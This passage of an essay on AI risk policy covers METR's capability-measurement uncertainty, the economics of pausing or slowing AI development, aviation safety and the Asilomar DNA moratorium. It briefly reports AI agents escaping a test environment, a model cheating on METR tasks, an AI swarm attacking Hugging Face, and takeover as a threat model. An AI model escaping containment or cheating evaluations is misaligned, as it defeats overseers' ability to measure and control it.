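| 0.5°C | less than 1 | 8 |
| 0.2°C | 2 | 50 |
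| 0.1°C | 8 | 200 |
| 0.05°C | 32 | 800 |

Adding an equal number of years without spraying doubles the length of each test. Real tests would take even longer, because the oceans take years to respond and one warm year tends to follow another.

On these assumptions, MacMynowski and colleagues are right about the global average. A test that cooled the planet by 0.1°C, perhaps a tenth of what a full programme might aim for, could detect the effect within about sixteen years. But regional temperature and rainfall matter most to a farmer, and Robock and colleagues are right about those. A small test would take centuries to measure a change in one region's temperature, and rainfall is even more variable. Climate models could narrow this gap, but the bound would then depend on the models as well as the test.

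A successful test would also leave out some of the dangers of a full programme. If governments relied on the haze instead of cutting emissions, greenhouse gases would keep accumulating. If a war or political dispute then stopped the spraying, most of the warming it had masked would arrive within a decade or two. A related danger, which measuring droplets cannot assess, is that the mere prospect of a cheap remedy may weaken the case for cutting emissions. This is why Parson lists geoengineering among the technologies whose risks depend on human responses.

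### When the tests run out of hard tasks

AI evaluators have to measure a succession of new models, each more capable than the last, whereas the droplets in a geoengineering test would behave the same tomorrow as they do today. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers first estimate how long a human expert takes to complete each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. They then fit a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. It measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works.

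To put an upper limit on this length, METR needs tasks that the model fails. If a model completes nearly everything, the researchers can tell that its horizon is long but not how long. The confidence intervals METR (2026) published in January show this.

| Model | Estimated horizon, in minutes | Confidence interval | Upper limit divided by lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32 to 106 | 3.3 |
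| o3 | 121 | 74 to 201 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117 to 480 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170 to 729 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, on the older set of tasks | 289 | 110 to 1,268 | 11.5 |

(METR corrected an error in its method in March, which affected some of these estimates.)

The last two rows show the same model before and after METR raised the number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The ratio of the interval's upper end to its lower end fell by more than half. Better tests can therefore make a measurement useful again after models have become too capable for the earlier tests. But experts had completed only five of those 31 tasks under timed conditions, and the times for the rest were estimates.

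The improvement did not last. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a ratio of about 6.5, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, the ratio for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 8, or far higher, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating.

These intervals describe capability, and a capable model is not necessarily dangerous. The same skill can help someone attack a computer network or defend it. A regulator who wanted to permit only models below a certain capability would still have a problem, because the limit might fall anywhere inside a very wide interval.

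METR published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to the rest of the title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Open-ended tasks are closer to real research, but people have to mark them, which is slower than an automatic check and leaves more room for disagreement.

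The human times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, treating those times as uncertain, and found that the intervals widened by 14 per cent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two experts would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, or about five months of progress if horizons double every four months. The growth rate, however, changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. Regulators could therefore be fairly confident about how soon they will need harder tests while remaining unsure what present models can do.

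Evaluators also have little time. METR's evaluations normally take at least a week or two, and for its September review of Claude Opus 5.5, METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks. Each new model has to be evaluated again because the quantity being measured changes over time.

Some critics think the benchmarks exaggerate how fast AI is improving in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compared extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. He found that the length of real research tasks that AI completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. If Naam is right, society has more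 time to find and correct failures than the charts suggest.

### Why flying became safer

Commercial aviation shows that a dangerous technology can become safer as it spreads. *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (Barnett and Reig Torres, 2024) calculates that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk per boarding fell to about a fortieth, while the number of passengers a year grew more than tenfold between 1970 and 2019. Extrapolating from the early rate would have predicted far more deaths than occurred.

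The growth of aviation helped make flying safer because it supplied failures to study. After two Comet jets broke up in flight in 1954, British investigators put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside. It split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, which showed that metal fatigue was the cause, and designers elsewhere learned from the result. Most failures are much less serious. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have sent more than two million confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which does not regulate them.

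These failures were frequent enough to reveal patterns. The industry survived them, and even a crash that killed everyone on board left a wreck and people to investigate it. Governments insisted on investigations and could force airlines to act on the findings. If any of these three conditions had been missing, more flying might have brought only more crashes. Engineers can learn little from a technology that fails once a century, and nothing from one whose first failure is irreversible.

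The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to develop in a broadly similar way. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They distinguish inventing a more capable model from adopting it, and argue that adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. A hospital or a power company will want to see a system work in less important jobs before trusting it with vital ones. This would give people time to notice failures and adapt.

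Narayanan and Kapoor also think much of the protection belongs outside the model. A company can't reliably train an AI to refuse to write fraudulent emails, since a request for one may look just like a request for an honest email. But email services can filter the messages and banks can check the payments. These defences work whichever model an attacker uses, including one that nobody tested. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that adaptation is automatic, and they want governments to require reports of AI failures and fund research that reduces uncertainty. They also take seriously the gradual harms that Kasirzadeh describes, such as inequality and loss of trust.

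Their case is strong for failures like those in aviation. Wrong medical advice, faulty code and self-driving car crashes happen often enough for researchers to count them, and they rarely threaten anyone beyond the people involved. Investigators could study what had happened even when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026. Their case is weaker for gradual damage to public debate or employment, because there is no single event to examine and people disagree about the cause.

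The argument from slow adoption is weakest where a developer is the first to use its own technology. An AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for hospitals or power companies to adopt it. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026, according to which AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. That estimate is uncertain, and Naam's evidence points the other way, but slow adoption elsewhere in the economy would not delay a danger that arises inside the laboratory.

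Even in aviation, the lessons of one accident have sometimes come too late to prevent another. Boeing fitted its 737 MAX with software that could push the nose down when a single sensor gave a false reading. A crash in October 2018 revealed the fault, and Boeing was still working on a correction when a second aircraft crashed less than five months later. The two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had sold the same design for years, so it could repair every aircraft of that type. An AI company may replace its model before anyone has finished investigating a failure, and the findings may not apply to the new model.

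## Choosing between a pause, a slower pace and going on

When nobody can bound a danger, or a bound will not last as the technology spreads, someone still has to decide whether the work should stop, slow down or continue. Economists have studied such decisions since the 1970s, at first for roads, dams and forests. They found that waiting can be valuable even to people who don't mind risk, if they will learn something in the meantime.

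### What waiting is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a piece of land when the consequences would become clear only later. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners often replace an uncertain future benefit with its average value, and this leads them to approve irreversible projects too often. The average leaves out the value of being able to wait and choose either course once the facts are known. Economists call this option value, or quasi-option value.

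Suppose a new technology has a 5 per cent chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, releasing it costs 30 and nobody can undo the damage. If it is safe, it yields 1 in each of two periods. Going ahead at once is worth

0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 30 = 0.4

This is more than zero, so an analyst who compared releasing the technology now with never releasing it would approve.

Now suppose the developers wait one period, with a chance *q* that research reveals during that time whether the technology is safe. If it proves safe, they release it and gain 1 in the remaining period. If the research reveals nothing, releasing it is worth 0.95 − 1.5 = −0.55, so they never release it. Waiting is therefore worth 0.95*q*, and it is better than going ahead if *q* is above 0.42.

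The option value in this example is also 0.95*q*, because an analyst who ignored the chance of learning would value waiting at zero. Option value is never negative, but waiting can still be a mistake. If *q* is 0.2, waiting is worth 0.19, less than half the value of going ahead. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, criticised another economist for confusing the option value with the net advantage of waiting. They noted that Arrow and Fisher had never claimed that irreversibility alone was a reason not to act.

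*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) showed that companies face the same problem when they decide whether to build a factory now or wait to see what happens to prices. In both cases, waiting has value only because the decision-maker learns from it.

The threshold of 0.42 depends on the details of the example. If the research wrongly clears one harmful technology in ten, waiting is worth only 0.8*q*, and the threshold rises to 0.5. If a safe technology yields 1 in each of ten periods, the developers will eventually release it even if they learn nothing. Waiting one period then loses 0.95 in expected benefits and avoids 1.5*q* in expected harm, so waiting is better only if *q* is above 0.63. If the harm is 300 and the benefits last a hundred periods, the threshold falls to 0.06. The case for delay is strongest when the harm is very large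 compared with the benefit lost in one period.

These are all-or-nothing choices. When people can choose any scale, the prospect of learning more does not always favour a smaller start. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that it favours a smaller start more often than economists had recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

### Learning without scaling up

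Fisher and Hanemann distinguished dependent learning, which requires some development, from independent learning, which does not. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast, but biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down. If people can learn only by developing, they have a stronger reason to do some development. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was often the more realistic assumption for environmental harm. They also thought researchers should check which kind of learning applied and how much development it would require.

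Experimenters could measure how readily nitrogen fuses without exploding a bomb, so the bomb calculation was a case of independent learning. Solar geoengineering is at least partly a case of dependent learning, because some of its effects would appear only at nearly full scale.

Suppose the developers in the example can release the technology to 10 per cent of users for one period, then withdraw it unless the trial shows it is safe. Let *r* be the chance that the trial reveals the truth. If the harm is proportional to the scale, the trial yields 0.095 in expected benefits and 0.15 in expected harm, so its expected value is 0.95*r* − 0.055. If any release causes the full harm, its expected value is 0.95*r* − 1.405.

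| Choice | 30 per cent chance of learning the truth | 60 per cent chance | 90 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead at once | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Wait one period | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Small trial, harm proportional to scale | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Small trial, full harm from any release | −1.12 | −0.84 | −0.55 |

If waiting and a trial are equally likely to reveal the truth, waiting is slightly better. But a trial often reveals more, and if its harm is proportional to its scale, its chance of revealing the truth needs to be only about six percentage points higher than that of waiting for it to be the better choice. Someone who expects to learn nothing by waiting should run the trial if *r* is above 0.48, and otherwise go ahead without one.

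If any release causes the full harm, even a trial that is certain to reveal the truth has negative value, because it carries the whole risk for a tenth of the first period's benefit. Whether a small trial is safer therefore depends on whether the harm would stay local, in Taleb's sense, or spread. AI could cause both kinds of harm. The harm from a chatbot's bad medical advice grows with the number of people who ask it for advice, but a single AI system permanently escaping human control might be enough to cause the full harm.

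Developers may not know which kind of harm they face. A trial with a 90 per cent chance of revealing the truth is then better than full release only if they think a harmful technology has less than about a 30 per cent chance of doing all its damage during the trial.

### Speed limits when the firm knows more than the regulator

A regulator usually has to make this choice for a company that knows more about the technology than the regulator does and has different interests. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines this problem and both kinds of learning in one economic model. The technology is either good or bad for society, and at each date the company chooses its scale, which it can increase but never reduce. Both the company and the regulator learn more as the scale grows and as time passes.

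The two kinds of learning can depend on each other. For example, a side effect might appear only after many people have used the technology for several years, so neither a large, short trial nor a small, long one would reveal it.

The firm may gain more than its share of the benefits or escape some of the harm. The regulator does not know what the firm has learned or how far the firm's interests differ from society's. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore look for the rule that gives society the best result in the worst case.

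They find that an adaptive speed limit does this. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. At each date, it forbids the firm to exceed the scale this plan would reach, but charges nothing below that limit. As evidence arrives, the limit can rise, or it can stay in place for a while, which amounts to a pause.

No rule can guarantee a better result than the regulator's own plan, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the speed limit never gives a worse result than that plan. If the firm moves as fast as the limit allows, it follows the regulator's plan. If it goes more slowly, it has learned something worrying or expects to learn something useful. The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, so any reason that makes it slow down is also good enough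 for society.

In the earlier example, suppose the firm receives all the benefits of its technology but bears only 10 of the 30 in harm. If the only options were to release it now or never, the firm would refuse to release it only if it thought the chance of harm was above 1 in 6. Society would want it to refuse above 1 in 16. So if the firm refuses, it must have seen more than enough evidence to convince society.

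Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, if the number of possible scales is finite, this is the only rule that gives the same guarantee and that the regulator would never later want to change. A rule that rewarded the firm for approaching the limit could give the same guarantee at the start. But the regulator would later want to remove the reward, because a firm with bad news would stop sooner without it.

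The guarantee may not be worth much. A regulator that knows very little might not allow the technology at all, and the guaranteed benefit to society would then be zero. The result also assumes that the regulator can see how far the firm has scaled up and can enforce the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where the limit should be or who should set it.

They note that earlier models dealt with only one kind of learning. They class *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), as a model of learning by waiting, and *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, by Joshua Gans (2025), as a model of learning by doing. The two models lead to nearly opposite recommendations. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that society should adopt a potentially dangerous technology gradually, while Gans concludes that faster adoption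 is generally better if people discover the harms only through use, especially if they can reverse the adoption.

### What slowing down does to the risk

In the two-period example, nothing bad could happen while the developers waited. But an AI company that stops developing new models will probably keep running its existing ones. Gan (Li Gan, not Joshua Gans) therefore separates two sources of danger. State hazard comes from operating a model and builds up with every month of use. Step hazard comes from creating a more capable model and builds up with every gain in capability, however long the gain takes.

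Let *F* be capability, which rises from 0 to 1 over the period in question. With no pauses and no safety research, the total hazard is

*H* = ∫ *h*(*F*) × *t*′(*F*) d*F* + ∫ *k*(*F*) d*F*

Here *h* is the hazard per month of operating a model, *t*′ is the number of months spent per unit of capability, and *k* is the hazard per unit of capability gained. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Slower development increases *t*′ and therefore the first integral, but it doesn't change the second.

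In Gan's main scenario, development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, which corresponds to a total hazard of about 1.39. Half of this hazard comes from each of the two sources. If development took twice as long and nobody learned anything more about safety, the hazard from operating models would double. The total hazard would rise to about 2.08, and the chance of catastrophe to 87.5 per cent.

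Slowing down therefore helps only if people use the time to make later models safer. For a short pause, Gan's formula for the hazard saved per month is

*m* × *A* − *w*

where *m* is the safety knowledge gained in a month, *A* is the hazard still to come, and *w* is the monthly hazard of running the current model. A month of safety research at the usual rate removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard in the scenario. At the start of the eighteen months, one month's pause saves about 0.117 of the total hazard of 1.39. The saving then shrinks and turns into a loss shortly before month 16, because the current model has become dangerous and there is little later hazard left to prevent. If the company moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety work during the pause, pausing remains worthwhile until month 16.7. If it uses all its computing power to serve customers, the limit is month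 14.8.

On these assumptions, a company that waits for an alarming model before pausing may wait too long. It might do better to switch the model off, an option Gan does not consider.

Gan's most effective policy lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8 per cent. The company spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then does the same development it would have done had it gone on at full speed. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so by then that development needs only an eighth of the company's total instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. They get no service for thirty months, which few companies could survive without outside money.

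The 8 per cent is not directly comparable with the 75 per cent, because Gan calculated it on the assumption that safety research is only 69 per cent as productive as in the full-speed case. At equal productivity, the policy's advantage would be larger.

A more serious reservation is that the inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. Gan treated the group's 40 per cent risk under regulation as the effect of a year's pause and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to bring the risk to that level. Because Gan assumed that a pause would make AI safer, the scenario cannot show that it would, though it can show what else follows from the assumption, such as when a pause would do the most good.

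The best time to pause depends on whether lessons from early models apply to later ones. In the main scenario they all do, and the best time is immediately. A year's pause that moves development resources to safety then reduces the risk from 75 to 15 per cent. If half the knowledge becomes useless as models improve, and safety research on the strongest models is three times as productive as at the start, the best time to begin is after about nine months. The risk is then 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for pausing immediately.

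### Stopping until safety is shown

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that people could do so safely and controllably.

Their case is strongest if the first uncontrolled superintelligence could do all the damage, because a small trial would then be no safer than full release. The benefits might last for centuries, so a delay would lose relatively little of them. In the example with a harm of 300 and a hundred periods of benefit, even a 7 per cent chance of learning the truth in the next period was enough to justify waiting.

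Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project takes a similar view in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and he wants to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely.

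Others argue that precaution does not require a reliable probability. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) responds to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that governments should not restrict AI on the basis of such uncertain estimates. He recommends the maximin rule, under which a regulator chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He also thinks experts can roughly estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities that AI becomes extremely capable, that it has the wrong goals, and that it then destroys humanity. Past technologies and extinctions offer some evidence for each probability.

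Tokson is right that regulators often act without precise figures, but maximin is a poor way to choose how long to wait. In the two-period example, it favours withholding the technology until someone proves it safe, even if the chance of ever finding out is one in a million. The rule gives no weight to the benefits. It also gives no clear answer when stopping could also lead to catastrophe, such as a pandemic that better AI might have prevented.

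A ban that lasts until there is scientific consensus may also become permanent if scientists can learn how a superintelligence behaves only by building one. Supporters can reply that the statement would still allow research on less capable systems, but that research helps only if its lessons apply to much more capable ones.

Delay can also do permanent harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes in its guidance on option value that the costs of a policy may be irreversible too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, gives the example of his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

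### Going on and learning from mistakes

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic case for going on. He argued that people discover how to make things safe largely by trying them and correcting what goes wrong. If regulators allow only trials that are guaranteed to do no harm, society loses the knowledge the other trials would have produced. He preferred to build a general ability to cope with surprises, since nobody can prepare specifically for dangers they haven't foreseen.

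The history of aviation supports his argument, as does that of many medicines. The argument is also the best answer to demands that developers list every possible harm before they begin. But it depends on failures that people can survive and learn from, as they did in aviation. It therefore suits harm that grows in proportion to the size of a trial much better than harm that any release, however small, can cause in full.

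In 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen offered a different argument for going on. He wrote on his blog, *Marginal Revolution*, that nobody had foreseen the long-term effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, and nobody could foresee those of AI. He thought that people who argue at length about extinction convince themselves that the future is predictable, partly because destruction is easier to imagine than the many ways a society might adapt. In his view, extinction was a distant possibility, but so was every other particular future. He concluded that "we should take the plunge".

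Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to conclude that everything will be fine because nobody knows what will happen. Alexander imagined astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, but that would not be a reason to relax.

Alexander also considered whether Cowen could appeal to past experience. No major invention has wiped out humanity, which suggests a low risk. But Alexander counted about a dozen times when a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a very high one. Relying on either comparison requires a reason to prefer it over the other. Cowen also can't show that extinction is unlikely by listing a hundred possible futures, because they may not be equally probable.

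Alexander is right that ignorance does not make a danger small. But his rule of assigning a probability of 50 per cent under complete ignorance is hardly better than assuming the danger is small, because the answer depends on how the question is worded. Someone could give 50 per cent to "AI kills everyone" and 50 per cent to "AI makes everyone rich", which would leave no probability for any other outcome.

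A better version of Cowen's argument is that uncertainty is no reason to wait if people will learn nothing by waiting. In the two-period example, going ahead is then worth 0.4 and waiting is worth nothing. But this result assumes a 5 per cent chance of harm. Going ahead has a negative expected value once that chance is above 6.25 per cent, and Alexander put the risk of extinction from AI at 33 per cent. Cowen therefore needs to argue that the risk is low, which he cannot do by saying that nobody can predict it.

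Koh and Sanguanmoo give some evidence from recent experience for going on. In 2023, many public figures signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the call premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught researchers a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment. Nobody was injured, so the claim of no significant harm may still be fair, but several years without a disaster are weak evidence about systems that do not exist yet.

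### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei agrees that a pause made little sense in 2023, but because he thinks researchers could not have made good use of the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people much, and he compares studying the dangers of AI on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, he considered current models a "gold mine" of information about how AI can go wrong. In the terms of the worked example, he believes *q* has risen.

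He also thought the danger was growing faster. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and he feared that in six to twelve months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet. He wanted companies to slow the growth in capability, and thought one or two extra years of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed outside evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on speed agreed among democratic countries, and an attempt at global coordination.

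Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed five principles for legislation. One is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the period substantially. The waiting period resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit if the agency adjusts it in response to evidence, but a fixed period would not adapt.

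Lifland welcomes the waiting period but calculates that it would gain much less than one or two years. If it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in AI models, his group's forecasting model predicts a median delay of about two months before AI fully automates AI research. AI would automate nearly all white-collar work about three and a half to five months later. These forecasts are very uncertain, but Amodei would need either a much longer waiting period or substantial delays from his other proposals to gain the time he wants.

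In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts without argument that good choices can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz accepts that careful work solves most of the safety problems of today's systems, but does not think it will be enough for superintelligence. He adds that Anthropic, by competing to build the strongest models, encourages other companies to race.

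One clear advantage of a slower pace over a complete stop is that researchers can keep studying new models, which matters if they learn more from stronger ones. But each new model still brings a step hazard, and companies keep running the old ones in the meantime. If companies spend the extra months improving their products, slowing down could leave everyone in more danger than before.

### When rivals do not pause

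Koh and Sanguanmoo's model has only one firm, and Gan represents a rival only as a deadline. In practice, a rival may release the technology while the leader waits. The leader's choice then depends on what kind of harm the technology could cause.

In the two-period example, if *q* is 0.8, waiting is worth 0.76 when nobody else acts. If the harm happens only once, whoever releases the technology first, a leader that waits while a rival goes ahead suffers the expected harm of 1.5 and can gain only 0.95 by joining in later, a total of −0.55. Waiting is then better than going ahead only if the chance that the rival goes ahead is below about 27 per cent. If each developer's release causes separate harm, the leader cannot prevent the rival's part by going ahead or by waiting, so it should wait just as it would if it were alone.

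With a single shared harm, two developers in the same position each get 0.76 if both wait and 0.4 if both go ahead, so neither has a reason to break a pause that it trusts the other to keep. This changes if being first brings a large enough advantage. If a developer that goes ahead alone gains an extra 0.4, it does better by going ahead whatever the other does. Both would still prefer a joint pause to both going ahead, but an agreement to pause would then need enforcement as well as trust.

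Governments gave little sign of such trust in September 2026. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. But later that month, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

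Amodei wants to slow down without letting China overtake the United States. According to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and better protection against model theft. These measures could give American companies more time, though they might also make an agreement with China harder to reach. Lifland would have the United States pause first, partly to show China that it was serious. If negotiations failed and China kept racing, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the lead.

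How long the leader can wait depends on its lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that the closest rival is four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. In Gan's scenario, reducing the most advanced model's monthly risk to an acceptable ceiling takes at least 17 months with all computing power devoted to safety. That fits into the 30 months available, made up of 18 months of normal development and a 12-month delay. If safety research were half as productive, it would take more than 34 months, and no policy could meet the ceiling before the rival caught up.

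Amodei believes that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland expects to need many years, so he thinks an international agreement is probably essential. They disagree largely about how much a month of research can improve safety, which, as Gan points out, nobody has measured.

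## What was learned during pauses in biology

Biologists have paused dangerous lines of research several times since the 1970s, so there is some record of what people learn during a pause. One pause stopped certain experiments in early genetic engineering, another stopped experiments that might make viruses more dangerous, and a third concerns organisms that nobody has yet made. For each, we can ask what stopped, what research was meant to resolve the concern, what that research found, and what ended the pause.

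### Recombinant DNA

In 1971, the biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to join genes from a monkey virus to genes from bacteria. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and the next step might have been to put the joined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991) recounts that the scientist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. Berg postponed putting the DNA into *E. coli*. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he could not say with certainty that he and his staff were safe.

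The virus had contaminated early polio vaccines, and by 1973 the available information on several million recipients showed no change in their cancer rates. This was reassuring, but these people had received the virus itself, not gut bacteria that carried its genes and could multiply, so the evidence did not bound the danger from such bacteria.

In 1973, researchers announced a much easier way to join DNA from different organisms, making what is called recombinant DNA. In July 1974, a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The request had no legal force, but everyone seems to have complied.

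The committee wanted the pause to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. Its main plan for achieving this was an international meeting, which about 150 scientists attended in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California.

The participants had little new evidence to discuss. Two British researchers presented tests suggesting that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to pass genes to other gut bacteria, but otherwise the discussion relied mostly on scenarios. James Watson, who had signed the call for a moratorium, demanded an end to it, and Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. Fredrickson points out that the answers would eventually have to come from the experiments that were on hold.

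The meeting produced a new approach to safety called biological containment, which means working with organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, led a session on it. On the last morning, the participants voted overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards. Only four or five people, including Watson, opposed the organisers' full statement.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, adopted the statement as interim rules the next day and issued full guidelines in 1976. The guidelines matched containment to the estimated hazard. Time's *Shaping Life In the Lab* explains that researchers could do low-risk experiments on an open bench, while riskier ones needed stronger precautions. The hazard estimates were largely guesses. Fredrickson writes that one Asilomar working group assigned its containment levels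 arbitrarily.

### The evidence that came after Asilomar

Better evidence came after the pause ended. At a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists saw no serious risk that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* would turn into an epidemic germ. NIH scientists, including Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, also measured the risk by experiment. They took a virus that causes tumours in rodents and tested whether its DNA could still cause disease after they had separated it from the virus or put it into bacteria.

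In one of these studies, *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) reported that bare polyoma DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice by injection. Mice that swallowed small amounts of the DNA did not become infected. These results made infection by bare DNA, one of the feared routes, look much less likely, at least for polyoma.

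The historian Susan Wright argues that the planners designed the tests to reassure people. In a planning meeting transcript quoted by Grist, one participant said that using known pathogens would make more scientific sense but would go "politically in the wrong direction". Wright also says that some animals developed tumours and that no major journal published those results. Her claim about publication seems overstated, since the team published a paper on tumours in hamsters in *Science* in 1979. Her criticism of the design is stronger, because a test with a weakened bacterium and one rodent virus cannot bound the danger from hardier bacteria or from human pathogens.

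NIH made its first major revision of the guidelines in December 1978 and then revised them about every three months. By then, American researchers had completed more than 250 studies with recombinant molecules. If none of them did any harm, the rule of three puts the risk of harm per study below about 1.2 per cent. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports that researchers had since carried out hundreds of millions of experiments without incident. For 300 million experiments, the upper limit on the risk is one in 100 million per experiment. These limits apply only to the kinds of experiment that researchers did, and the guidelines had kept some of the most worrying kinds out of the sample.

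Biologists also discovered that genes move between species in nature. This is the same sort of evidence as cosmic rays striking the Moon, but nobody at Asilomar could use it because nobody yet knew how common this was.

About 25 years after the conference, Berg said that "we overestimated the risks, but we had no data as a basis for deciding". Some accounts date the remark to 2007. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) quotes it alongside the opposite view from Watson, who came to regard the moratorium as a mistake. Berg's case is stronger for the pause itself, which lasted about seven months. Keeping the strictest rules for the nearly four years that followed is harder to defend, because tests like those of Rowe and Martin could have begun sooner.

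### What Asilomar left out

The conference organisers deliberately excluded biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whom Grace quotes, complained that the conference considered only the experiments its participants wanted to do and ignored commercial uses and misuse. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter asking for public involvement in the decision, but the conference never formally discussed it. Years of angry town meetings, draft laws and lawsuits followed.

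Berg replied that the excluded problems were still far in the future, and that the participants expected others to deal with them as they became "imminent and estimable". This is a fair answer about gene therapy, which was then many years away, but a poor one about weapons. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it emerged that Soviet scientists had used recombinant DNA to engineer biological weapons, in a programme that was already growing when the scientists met at Asilomar. The reassuring record since 1975 therefore concerns accidents, and is little evidence about what people can do with the technique on purpose.

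Berg thought that scientists had earned the public's trust by raising the alarm about their own work and inviting journalists to watch the debate. He was probably right, but people who lived near the laboratories had no vote, even though they would have borne part of the risk.

### Counting laboratory accidents

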